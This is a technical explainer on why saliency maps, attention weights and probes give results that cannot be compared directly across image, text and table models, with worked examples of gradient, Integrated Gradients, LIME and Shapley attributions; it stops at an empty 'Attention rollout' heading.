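# Saliency, attention and probing as explanations of image, text and table models, and why their results cannot be compared directly

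## What do a saliency map, an attention map and a probe each measure?

Saliency maps, attention weights and probes are three common tools for explaining what a neural network does. A saliency map scores every part of an input by how much it mattered to one prediction. Attention weights are numbers that some networks compute while making a prediction, and many people read them as a sign of which parts of the input were important. A probe is a small extra classifier trained to detect some property in a network's internal numbers. Researchers use all three tools on images, text and tables. The kind of data a network reads is called its *modality*. You mostly can't apply a result from one modality directly to another, even though the tools have the same names in each. The first reason is that each kind of data enters a network differently.

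### How an image, a sentence and a table row enter a network

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using parameters (numbers fixed by training), and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer produces the output, such as a score for "dog" or the probability that a borrower defaults. A middle layer's result for a particular input is a *hidden representation*, a list of numbers with no labels attached.

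Transformers now handle images, text and tables. A transformer takes a sequence of *tokens* and first turns each one into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. In each layer, attention then moves information between tokens, and a second component transforms each token on its own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a running sum, in which a token's hidden representation at any depth is its embedding plus everything the layers so far have added.

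In text, the original case, the tokens are pieces of words, and the model has a learned embedding for each piece. For images, the Vision Transformer, which *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced, cuts the image into square patches, flattens each patch into a list of pixel values and multiplies that list by a learned matrix to get an embedding. An image of H by W pixels with patches P pixels wide gives HW/P² tokens, so a 224-pixel square with 16-pixel patches gives 196. The model adds a position embedding to each patch, but at the start of training these embeddings carry no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the model has to learn which patches are neighbours. *Vision Conformer* (2023) points out that the grid arbitrarily splits anything that spans several patches.

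Models process tables in different ways. The FT-Transformer, from *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data* (2021), turns each column of a row into one embedding, so a row with three numerical and two categorical columns gives five embeddings. Attention runs among the columns of that one row. The newer *tabular foundation models* take in a whole labelled table and predict labels for new rows without further training. According to the technical report *TabPFN-3* (2026), over the last year they have replaced gradient-boosted trees, the default method for decades, as the strongest predictors on small and medium-sized benchmarks.

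In *Weights & Caches* (2026), where language models write the parameters of such a network from scratch, the first step is to standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Each resulting number is multiplied by a fixed vector of 192 numbers and added to a second fixed vector to give the cell's embedding. All the feature columns share the same two vectors, and nothing marks which column a cell came from, so an age one standard deviation above average and an income one standard deviation above average start out with the same embedding. Attention then alternates between cells in the same row and cells in the same column, starting with rows. Most table transformers do something similar because attention among all cells at once would require too much computation, as *Benchmarking Attention for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains.

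The meaning of "token" varies among table models. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that a token is a table cell in TabPFNv2 and Mitra but an entire row in TabICLv2. The meaning has also changed between versions of TabPFN. The review *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists the token as a row in the first version, then as cells grouped in pairs, then in triplets, and in the latest version as a row again, after compression.

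### Three tools, three questions

A saliency map measures how much a model's output depends on each *feature* of the input. A feature is any unit of the input that can receive a score, such as a pixel, a patch, a word piece or a table column, and the score is its *attribution*. Researchers compute the scores either from gradients (how fast the output changes as the feature changes) or by removing features and recording how the output changes. The plain gradient method produces a map with the same shape as the input, with one score per pixel for a photograph. It works on any model with gradients, as Chaszczewicz (2023) notes in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, so the model needs neither tokens nor attention.

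Attention weights show only where one layer takes its information from. As Serrano and Smith (2019) describe in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, every variant of attention computes nonnegative weights that sum to 1, multiplies each item's representation by its weight, and adds up the results. An *attention weight* is thus a share between 0 and 1. A transformer produces many of them because each layer runs several attention calculations, called *heads*, in parallel.

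An attention weight describes one point in the middle of the calculation. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, contrast this with saliency methods, which typically cover the whole path from input to output. By the time a middle layer applies its weights, each token's representation may already contain information from other tokens. A large weight at the position of the word "not" therefore applies to whatever the earlier layers have gathered there, which may have little to do with "not".

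A probe measures what information can be read from a hidden representation. Researchers run the network on many labelled inputs, record the numbers at one layer, and train a simple classifier (the *probe*) to predict the label from those numbers. High accuracy on new inputs means that the information can be read from that layer, but it doesn't show that the network uses it. Barez and colleagues warn that a representation can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A probe's accuracy also describes a dataset, while saliency maps and attention weights describe a single input.

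### Two tokens and one attention head

A case small enough to work by hand shows how far the answers can diverge. One attention head mixes two tokens, with weight 0.9 on token 1 and 0.1 on token 2. What it mixes are *value vectors*, which the layer computes from each token's representation. Let token 1's value vector be (0, 1) and token 2's be (10, 0). The hidden representation is the weighted sum:

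0.9 × (0, 1) + 0.1 × (10, 0) = (1, 0.9)

Let the output be the first coordinate and nothing else, so the output is 1.

Token 1 gets 0.9 of the attention weight, but the whole output comes from token 2, which contributes 0.1 × 10 = 1, while token 1 contributes 0.9 × 0 = 0. Zeroing each value vector in turn confirms this. Setting token 1's vector to (0, 0) makes the representation (1, 0) and leaves the output at 1. If token 2's vector is zeroed instead, the representation becomes (0, 0.9) and the output drops to 0.

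Gradient scores can match either attention or zeroing, depending on whether they are multiplied by the input. If the first coordinate of token 1's value vector rose by one unit, the output would rise by 0.9. The same change to token 2 would raise it by 0.1, so the gradients alone match attention. Multiplying each gradient by the value actually present gives 0.9 × 0 = 0 for token 1 and 0.1 × 10 = 1 for token 2, which matches zeroing. Bastings and Filippova call the first measure *sensitivity* (how much a change in the input would change the output) and the second *saliency* proper (how much this input contributed).

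Suppose we also probe the second coordinate and run the head on many inputs, half with token 1 and half with a blank token in its place. The blank token receives the same attention weight but has the value vector (0, 0), so the second coordinate is 0.9 with token 1 and 0 without it. Any threshold between those values detects token 1 without error. The probe's perfect accuracy shows that the coordinate contains information about token 1, but the output does not depend on that coordinate.

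In the text model BERT, the separator token that marks the end of a passage receives very large attention weights. But Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the vectors that those weights multiply, on 992 sequences from Wikipedia, and found that the separator's vectors tend to be shorter where its weight is larger (a rank correlation of −0.69, against −0.06 for ordinary tokens). The two factors largely cancel, so the token contributes little. In the table model TabICLv2, Biloš and colleagues zeroed the last block of the component that compresses each row, and the model's accuracy fell by 28 percentage points. A new probe trained on the damaged representations still recovered the labels with accuracy 0.752, against 0.812 before the damage. Most of the class information had survived, but in a form that the later layers could no longer use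 properly.

So far, "removing" a token has meant setting its value vector to zero while leaving its attention weight unchanged. Suppose we instead delete token 1 from the input. The weights must still sum to 1, so token 2's weight rises from 0.1 to 1, the representation becomes (10, 0), and the output rises from 1 to 10.

| Measure | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.9 | 0.1 |
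| Fall in output when its value vector becomes zero | 0 | 1 |
| Fall in output when the token goes and the weights rescale | −9 | 1 |

Judged by the size of the effect, token 1 is irrelevant under the first kind of removal and nine times as important as token 2 under the second. Both results are correct because the two kinds of removal measure different facts about the same head. Token 1's content adds nothing to the output, but its presence reduces the share of attention that token 2 gets.

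Researchers have argued both for leaving the other attention weights unchanged and for rescaling them. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) proposes zeroing only the value vector, because altering the token itself would also change the attention weights, so the comparison would be with a different pattern of mixing. Serrano and Smith set attention weights to zero and rescale the rest, because otherwise the weighted sum would shrink towards zero in a way that did not occur in training. Rescaling is also current practice for models that process images and text together. In *WISH*, Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026) use a formula that accounts for the redistributed weight to estimate the effect of blocking image tokens. On the toy head, this formula gives exactly −9 and 1.

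Another choice is where to measure the effect. The score in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* uses the angle between hidden representations before and after zeroing (cosine distance) and does not measure the change in output. For the toy head, it gives about 0.26 for token 1 and 0.33 for token 2, so the two tokens look nearly equal. This describes the representation reasonably well, since half of it comes from token 1, but it is a poor description of the output.

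### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

Suppose token 1 is the word "superb" in a film review, token 2 is a comma, and the output is a score for "positive review". Setting the value vector of "superb" to zero does not change the score, and deleting the word raises it. An attention map that highlights "superb" would therefore be misleading, although almost anyone would find it convincing.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the standard names for two separate properties of an explanation. *Faithfulness* is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, and *plausibility* is how convincing it is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) explains that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the prediction is correct. In Jacovi and Goldberg's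 worst case, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and believes the explanation gives the model's real grounds.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that neither people's judgments of an explanation nor its usefulness to them can show that it is faithful. People cannot judge whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, since if they knew the reasoning they would not need the explanation. To show that a useful explanation can be unfaithful, they invent a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when content words are highlighted and would make better decisions, though none of the highlights reflect the model's reasoning. This example seems decisive against treating usefulness as proof of faithfulness, but usefulness is still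 worth measuring for its own sake.

The distinction has been easy to overlook with images, where people can look at the maps. Chaszczewicz recounts that researchers judged early saliency methods largely by how clean their maps looked, because they had no correct map to check them against.

### Scores, rankings and verdicts

People who set results from different modalities side by side may be comparing any of several things, and the conditions differ.

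Comparing raw scores has the strictest requirements. An attribution of 0.3 for an image patch and 0.3 for a table column are comparable only if the unit, the output scale and the reference are the same. The reference is the *baseline input*, a stand-in for "no information" against which a method measures a contribution. It is often a black image or, for a sentence, a row of mask tokens. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) report in *Explainability for Large Language Models* that, for text alone, the criteria for choosing a baseline remain unclear. Attention weights need no baseline, but they depend on how many tokens share the total. A weight of 0.1 is about twenty times an even share among 196 patches and half an even share among five columns.

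Comparing rankings of methods, such as whether gradients beat attention on both images and text, avoids the problem of different units, but it still requires the same test in each case. A common test removes the token that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the output moves. In the toy head, attention picks token 1 and the zeroing method picks token 2. If the test removes tokens by zeroing their value vectors, the output moves by 0 for attention's choice and 1 for the zeroing method's, so attention ranks lower. If the test deletes tokens and rescales, the output moves by 9 and 1, so attention ranks higher, even though the model and the explanations are the same. Deleting a word from a sentence is easy, but a patch of a photograph is usually painted over (Wahba and colleagues fill it with the dataset's average pixel value), so a ranking could reverse between text and images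 for this reason alone.

Verdicts about models are claims such as "this model relies on the background" or "this model bases its prediction on a few similar cases". Verdicts on two models can be compared without a common unit, but only if they address the same claim, in terms that make sense for both models, and use the same test and passing threshold. Jacovi and Goldberg would add that the answer should be graded and specific to particular models and tasks. Chaszczewicz similarly argues that a test's outcome depends on the method, the model and the task together.

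Biloš and colleagues show that a finding about attention in one model may not hold in another, even on the same data. Their three table models are almost equally accurate over 49 datasets (0.854, 0.864 and 0.860). For TabPFNv2, they tested a simple rule that predicts a new row's label by a vote of the labelled rows, weighted by the attention from the new row to each of them at a late layer. The rule alone reaches an accuracy of 0.804, so attention in that model is a fair guide to which examples the prediction depends on. With TabICLv2's attention weights, the same rule reaches 0.470 on the same tables. A comparison between a table model and an image model also changes the data and the tokens, and usually the test.

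## How is a saliency map computed for an image, a sentence and a table row?

Gradient methods are easiest to follow on a photograph, where every input number belongs to a visible pixel.

### Gradients on a photograph

An image classifier computes a score for each class. Let S(x) be the score for one class, say "gazelle", where x is the list of pixel values. If the model were linear, S(x) would equal w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, and the size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it very close to any given image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives ∂S/∂xᵢ. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the sizes of these derivatives as a saliency map. One backward pass through the network, the calculation also used in training, computes them all.

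A colour pixel has three values (red, green and blue) and so three derivatives. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value of the three. This discards the sign, so the map doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. In *SmoothGrad* (2017), Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer maps for ordinary photographs. They suggest that the sign in photographs depends on context, since a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one have gradients of opposite sign. The handwritten digits in their dataset are always white, so a positive gradient indicates evidence for the class.

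Gradient maps of photographs look grainy. Smilkov and colleagues followed the derivatives of a single pixel while adding a little noise to the image, too little for a person to notice. The derivatives fluctuated sharply, although the network kept classifying the image correctly. SmoothGrad averages the fluctuations out over n noisy copies of the image:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × the sum of ∂S/∂x at x + noise₁, …, x + noiseₙ

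Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and using more than 50 noisy copies changed the maps little. The evidence that the smoothed maps are better comes from visual inspection of 200 images. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that the grain might accurately reflect what the network does, in which case smoothing would make the map more plausible but less faithful.

Multiplying each derivative by the pixel's value, as in the two-token example, gives *gradient times input*. In a linear model, this product is wᵢxᵢ, exactly what pixel i adds to the score. But a pixel with value 0 always gets a saliency of 0, so if 0 stands for black, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. The multiplication can also add edges from the photograph to the map that are not in the gradients.

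Both methods fail when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit even though it is the only input. Their method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input:

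IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′) dα

With a baseline of 0, the slope in the example is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average slope is 0.5. The attribution is therefore 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in output. Integrated Gradients attributions always add up to the change in output, S(x) − S(x′), a property called *completeness*. Software approximates the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum of the attributions within 5% of S(x) − S(x′), though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000.

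Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. A curved path from the baseline to the input gives different attributions with the same sum, as *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes. Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line as the only path that always treats interchangeable features alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and proves uniqueness from other sets of axioms.

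Grad-CAM differentiates with respect to a late layer instead of the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a *feature map*, a grid of numbers showing where the filter responded. Write Aᵏ for the k-th feature map of the last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM averages the derivatives ∂S/∂Aᵏ over all cells of the grid to get one weight aₖ per map, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

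Grad-CAM = ReLU(a₁A¹ + a₂A² + …)

For the networks VGG and AlexNet, Grad-CAM computes a grid of only 14 by 14 values, which software then stretches over the photograph by interpolation. On a 224-pixel square, those 196 values cover about 50,000 pixels, so the heat map's soft edges come from the interpolation, not from the network. The ReLU also removes evidence against the class.

Newer image methods still use these formulas, but some apply them to values other than pixels. In *One Wave To Explain Them All*, Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025) apply SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients to wavelet coefficients, numbers that each describe a pattern at one place and scale. The resulting map can show separately how much a model relies on an elephant's outline and on the texture of its skin.

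### Merging hundreds of scores for one word

Words are discrete, with no values between "good" and "bad", so a model's output has no derivative with respect to a word. Researchers instead differentiate with respect to the word's embedding, which gives one derivative per dimension, or 768 per token in BERT. Single dimensions have no readable meaning, as *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) points out, so researchers have to combine the derivatives into one score per token.

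There is no standard rule for combining the derivatives across a token's embedding dimensions into one score. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) lists the mean of the derivatives, their L1 norm (the sum of absolute values), their L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) and their dot product with the embedding, which is gradient times input summed over the dimensions. *GlobEnc* (2022) also multiplies gradient by input but takes the L2 norm of the products, and *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) combines them with either a mean or an L2 norm.

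The choice can reverse the ranking of two words. Suppose embeddings have three dimensions, and gradient times input gives (0.8, −0.7, 0.1) for word A and (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) for word B.

| Merging rule | Word A | Word B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.2 | 0.6 | B |
| L2 norm | 1.07 | 0.37 | A |
| Mean absolute value | 0.53 | 0.20 | A |
| Largest absolute value (the rule for colour channels above) | 0.8 | 0.3 | A |

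Two papers could both report "gradient times input" for the same model and sentence and disagree about which word mattered more.

The sum is easier to defend than the norm. If the numbers in the example came from Integrated Gradients, the two words together would account for a change of 0.8 in the output. The sums add up to that change, while the norms add up to 1.44.

The norm of the products also depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. For example, an embedding (1, 1) with gradient (1, −1) gives the products (1, −1), which have sum 0 and norm 1.41. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes no predictions if the model's first step rotates them back. But the embedding becomes (1.41, 0) and the gradient becomes (0, −1.41), so both products are 0. The sum is still 0, but the norm drops to 0.

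Summing also has a weakness, because large opposing contributions cancel. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) summed Integrated Gradients over BERT's embedding dimensions and concluded that this cancellation is one reason randomising the model's weights affects text maps differently from image maps.

SmoothGrad is sometimes computed differently for text than for images. For images, Smilkov and colleagues averaged signed derivatives over noisy copies of the input. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) adds noise to the embeddings, takes the L2 norm of each token's gradient in every noisy copy, and averages the norms. A derivative that flips between +1 and −1 across the copies averages to about 0, but its norm averages to 1. Averaging norms therefore keeps much of the fluctuation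 that the image version was meant to remove. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses token attributions to steer language models, avoids this problem because it defines SmoothGrad as an average of the gradient vectors themselves.

For a language model, the user also has to choose which output to differentiate. An image classifier has a fixed list of classes, but a language model scores every possible next token. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) describes a contrastive version that differentiates the score of one word minus the score of another, for example "has" minus "have". The attributions then concern the choice between the two verb forms, and any effect common to both scores cancels.

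### LIME and Shapley values

LIME needs no derivatives and treats the model as a black box. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divide the input into parts that a person can recognise. For text these are words. For images they are *super-pixels*, connected regions of similar pixels that a separate segmentation program finds. LIME then makes many copies of the input with random parts switched off, runs the model on each copy, and fits a linear function g that predicts the model's output f from the pattern of parts that are on or off. It chooses the coefficients of g to minimise

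the sum over copies z of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where the weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) is larger for copies closer to the original input x. Only a fixed number of coefficients may differ from zero, and those coefficients are the attributions.

LIME switches off a whole word at once, so words need no merging, but several other details depend on the modality. The distance D is cosine distance for text and Euclidean distance for images. LIME leaves a switched-off word out of the word count and turns a switched-off image region grey. The segmentation program determines which image regions can get a score. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Switching regions on and off cannot explain this model, because the tone covers the whole image.

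LIME revealed a fault in a text classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. Its explanation for one post highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

LIME's weights π are a rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that a different choice of weights makes the same kind of regression return *Shapley values*, which game theorists use to divide a joint payoff among players. To get a feature's Shapley value, add the features one at a time, record how much the output changes when that feature joins, and average over all possible orders. For M features this is

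φᵢ = the sum over subsets S without i of [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

where |S| is the number of features in S and f(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The values add up to the difference between the actual output and the average output, so they have a form of completeness too. Lundberg and Lee called the regression version KernelSHAP. It gives a subset of size |S| the weight (M − 1) / [C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|)], where C(M, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. With four features, subsets of size 1 and 3 get a weight of 0.25 and subsets of size 2 get 0.125. Nearly empty inputs therefore count as much as nearly complete ones, whereas LIME gives nearly empty inputs little weight.

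Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can disagree even though each method's attributions sum to the change in output from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives x₁ the whole output of 1 because x₁ is the smaller number along the straight line between those points. Shapley values split the output equally because changing only one number from its baseline value leaves the minimum at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

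The number of subsets doubles with each feature. Ten columns have 1,024 subsets, while the 196 patches of a small image have about 10⁵⁹. Shapley values for images and long texts therefore rely on a sample of subsets or on coarser features, which is one reason the method suits tables best.

### Columns, units and decision trees

A table column already has a name and a meaning, so there is usually nothing to merge. The difficulty is that columns have different units. For example, a linear credit model's score might rise by 0.00002 for each euro of income and by 0.01 for each year of age. The applicant is 50 and earns 40,000 euros, while the averages are 35 years and 38,000 euros. For a linear model with independent columns, Lundberg and Lee give a column's Shapley value as its weight times the difference from the average, wᵢ(xᵢ − average of xᵢ).

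| Attribution | Income | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, income in euros | 0.00002 | 0.01 |
| Gradient, income in thousands of euros | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Gradient times input | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.04 | 0.15 |

Changing euros to thousands of euros reverses the gradient ranking. Gradient times input does not depend on the unit, but it does depend on where zero lies on the scale, and it assigns 0.8 to this applicant's income although the income is almost average. If the programmer standardises the columns first, zero becomes the average of each column and gradient times input gives 0.04 and 0.15, the same as the Shapley values. For photographs, the result similarly depends on which number represents black, but all the pixels share one scale.

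Categorical columns are also an obstacle, because the model's output has no derivative with respect to values such as "salaried", "self-employed" and "unemployed", just as it has none with respect to a word. A network can turn the category into an embedding, but then, as with text, the gradient has one value for each embedding dimension, and these have to be merged into a single score.

Gradients don't work for explaining ensembles of decision trees, such as gradient-boosted trees. A tree compares columns with thresholds and outputs a fixed number at each end point, or *leaf*. A small change in income leaves the output unchanged unless it crosses a threshold, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Integrated Gradients averages these zeros and so also gives zero to every column. Its guarantee of completeness doesn't apply because it requires a continuous function.

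Shapley values work on trees because they need only outputs. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, use a tree that predicts a disease risk of 80 if a patient has both fever and cough and 0 otherwise. A quarter of patients fall into each of the four combinations, so the two columns are independent. For a patient with both symptoms, the expected outputs are:

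- nothing known: 80/4 = 20
- only fever known: half of such patients also cough, so 80/2 = 40
- only cough known: 40
- both known: 80

If fever comes first, it adds 40 − 20 = 20 and cough adds 80 − 40 = 40. If cough comes first, it adds 20 and fever adds 40. Each symptom's average contribution is therefore (20 + 40)/2 = 30, and the two averages add up to 80 − 20 = 60.

The older Saabas method uses only the order in which the tree tests the columns. Lundberg and colleagues show why this is a problem by adding 10 to the risk whenever the patient coughs. The average output rises to 25 and the output for both symptoms to 90. The expected output is 45 with only fever known and 50 with only cough known, so the Shapley values are 30 for fever and (25 + 45)/2 = 35 for cough. The Saabas method gives cough 40 in the original tree, which tests fever first, but only 25 in the new tree, which tests cough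 first because it now matters more. Since a column's score can fall when the model starts to depend on it more, Saabas scores are unsafe to compare even between two trees on the same data.

Lundberg and colleagues also asked 34 people to divide the 60 points in the original example, and an equal split was the most common answer, which supports the plausibility of Shapley values. The example with the added 10 points is the argument for preferring them over Saabas scores.

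TreeSHAP computes Shapley values for trees without going through the subsets one by one. To find f(S) for a single subset S, a program follows the row down the tree, taking the row's own branch when a test uses a column in S. When a test uses any other column, the program follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way. TreeSHAP processes all subsets together, tracking what proportion of the subsets of each size reaches each branch, because the Shapley formula weights subsets by size. For T trees with at most L leaves and depth D, and a table with M columns, this reduces the computation from the order of T × L × 2ᴹ to T × L × D². With 100 columns and depth 10, a factor of about 10³⁰ becomes 100. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 such trees in 0.08 seconds.

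TreeSHAP has two versions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that one weights each branch of the tree by the share of training rows that followed it, while the other fills in unknown columns from a reference dataset, and that their results differ whenever columns are correlated.

### Current practice and its cost

For large language models, researchers still often use gradient times input because it takes little compute. *ABLE* (2026), which compares language models through their attributions, uses the dot-product version partly because it needs only one forward and one backward pass per sample. According to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), gradient times input is equivalent to Integrated Gradients with a single step, and researchers who study the internal mechanisms of language models rediscovered it and call it *attribution patching*. Relevance propagation, which passes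 the output score back through the layers by fixed rules, now also takes little compute. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) computes it as a modified gradient times input in one backward pass.

Recent papers disagree about whether Integrated Gradients is worth the extra computation on these models. *GrAInS* found it the most reliable of three gradient methods, both for language models and for models that also read images. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) found that it performs poorly on language models. The path in that paper starts from all-zero embeddings, and inputs near the start are unlike anything in training and have large gradients, which dominate the average. In the paper's example, early tokens get most of the credit and hide the decisive word, "Columbia". *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found little difference between the plain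 gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, using the average token of the reasoning chain as the baseline and only five steps.

These results don't settle the question, because the tasks and baselines differ, and *Jacobian Scopes* also merges by the L2 norm. Still, the objection to the zero embedding seems sound. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged from the start that it is not a valid text input, whereas a black image is a valid image. They defended it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms.

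With long prompts, people often want to know which passage mattered rather than which token. *Context attribution* scores whole passages. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) lists several ways to do this: gradient methods, linear models fitted to prompts with passages removed (much like LIME), and *leave-one-out*, which deletes one passage at a time. Leave-one-out takes one model call per passage plus one for the full prompt, and the paper studies how many calls are enough to approximate all the scores together. Leave-one-out scores need not add up to the total change in the output. In the fever example, removing either symptom lowers the risk from 80 to 40, so each symptom would score 40, for a total of 80, although the two together raise the risk by only 60.

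Tabular foundation models are transformers and have gradients, but recent work on explaining them has concentrated on Shapley values. TreeSHAP doesn't apply because these models contain no trees, and KernelSHAP is slow. With ten columns and 150 background rows to fill in the unknown values, trying every subset takes about 150,000 predictions to explain one row. In *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, Sena and Azevedo (2026) measured an average of 610 seconds for 50 rows over 14 datasets, ranging from 3.5 seconds to more than an hour. They had excluded datasets with many columns because of the computation required.

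Their alternative, ShapPFN, is a table model that outputs one contribution per column and adds these up to make its prediction. During training, a penalty pushes the contributions towards Shapley values. ShapPFN explains the same 50 rows in 0.06 seconds, and its contributions match KernelSHAP closely (R² = 0.963, where 1 is perfect agreement). Without the penalty, the contributions still add up exactly to the prediction, but R² is only 0.179. This is good evidence that two sets of attributions can both add up to the prediction and still divide the credit very differently. ShapPFN can explain only its own predictions this quickly, and they are somewhat less accurate than those of TabPFN v2 (0.848 against 0.872 on a scale where 0.5 is chance).

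Other researchers use tabular foundation models to explain other models. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses TabPFN to estimate the expected outputs f(S) when columns depend on one another, an approach that often outperforms earlier estimation methods. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates Shapley-style scores without any access to the model being explained.

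### The same method in three modalities

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, write all three kinds of input in one notation, as n features made of d numbers each, with d = 1 for a table column. The shared notation makes the formulas look alike, but the computations differ:

| Method | Image | Sentence | Table row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Largest of three colour derivatives per pixel | Norm or mean of hundreds of derivatives per token | One derivative per numerical column, in that column's units; zero for trees |
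| Gradient times input | Derivative times pixel value; always 0 where the value is 0 | Dot product with the embedding, or a norm of the products | Derivative times value; depends on where the scale starts |
| Integrated Gradients | Average gradient on a path from, usually, a black image | Average gradient on a path that often starts at zero embeddings, then merged | Average gradient on a path from a reference row; zero for trees |
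| SmoothGrad | Average of signed gradients over noisy images | Average of gradients or of their norms over noisy embeddings | Average over noisy rows; no small noise exists for categories |
| Grad-CAM | Coarse grid from a convolutional layer, stretched over the image | No direct counterpart in a text transformer | No counterpart, since columns have no spatial layout |
| LIME | Effect of greying out regions | Effect of deleting words | Effect of replacing column values |
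| Shapley values | Average effect of adding regions, from sampled subsets | Average effect of adding words or passages, from sampled subsets | Average effect of adding columns; fast and exact for trees |

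## What do attention weights show in text, image and table models?

A transformer calculates its attention weights anyway, so displaying them takes almost no extra computation, unlike making a saliency map. This helps explain why they are popular. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviewed research from 2020 to early 2024 on explaining attention-based models and found that attention-based techniques were the most common kind of explanation.

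### How a layer computes its weights

An attention head multiplies each token's representation by three learned matrices. This gives the token a *query*, a *key* and a value vector. To update token i, the head compares i's query with the key of every token j, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores z into weights A:

zᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

Aᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ) / (exp(zᵢ₁) + exp(zᵢ₂) + …)

output for token i = Aᵢ₁v₁ + Aᵢ₂v₂ + …

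Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. Scores of 2.2 and 0 give weights of 0.9 and 0.1, as in the earlier two-token example. Scores of 102.2 and 100 give the same weights, because only the differences between scores matter. A head therefore can't give every token a low weight, even when no token is relevant to it.

The base version of the Vision Transformer has 12 layers with 12 heads each. With 196 patches and one summary token, it computes 197 × 197 × 144 weights, or about 5.6 million, per image. Showing them as one "attention map" requires choosing a layer, a token whose weights to display and a way of merging the heads.

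Some of those choices produce maps of weights that can't affect the prediction. The Vision Transformer's classifier uses only the summary token, so the last layer's attention weights from one patch to another affect only patch representations that the model never uses.

Even the summary token's weights do not measure how much each input token influences the output, because earlier layers have already mixed information from different tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tested this on a six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The summary token's weights had a rank correlation of 0.69 with these changes in the first layer, but between −0.11 and 0.29 in the other five.

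### Attention rollout

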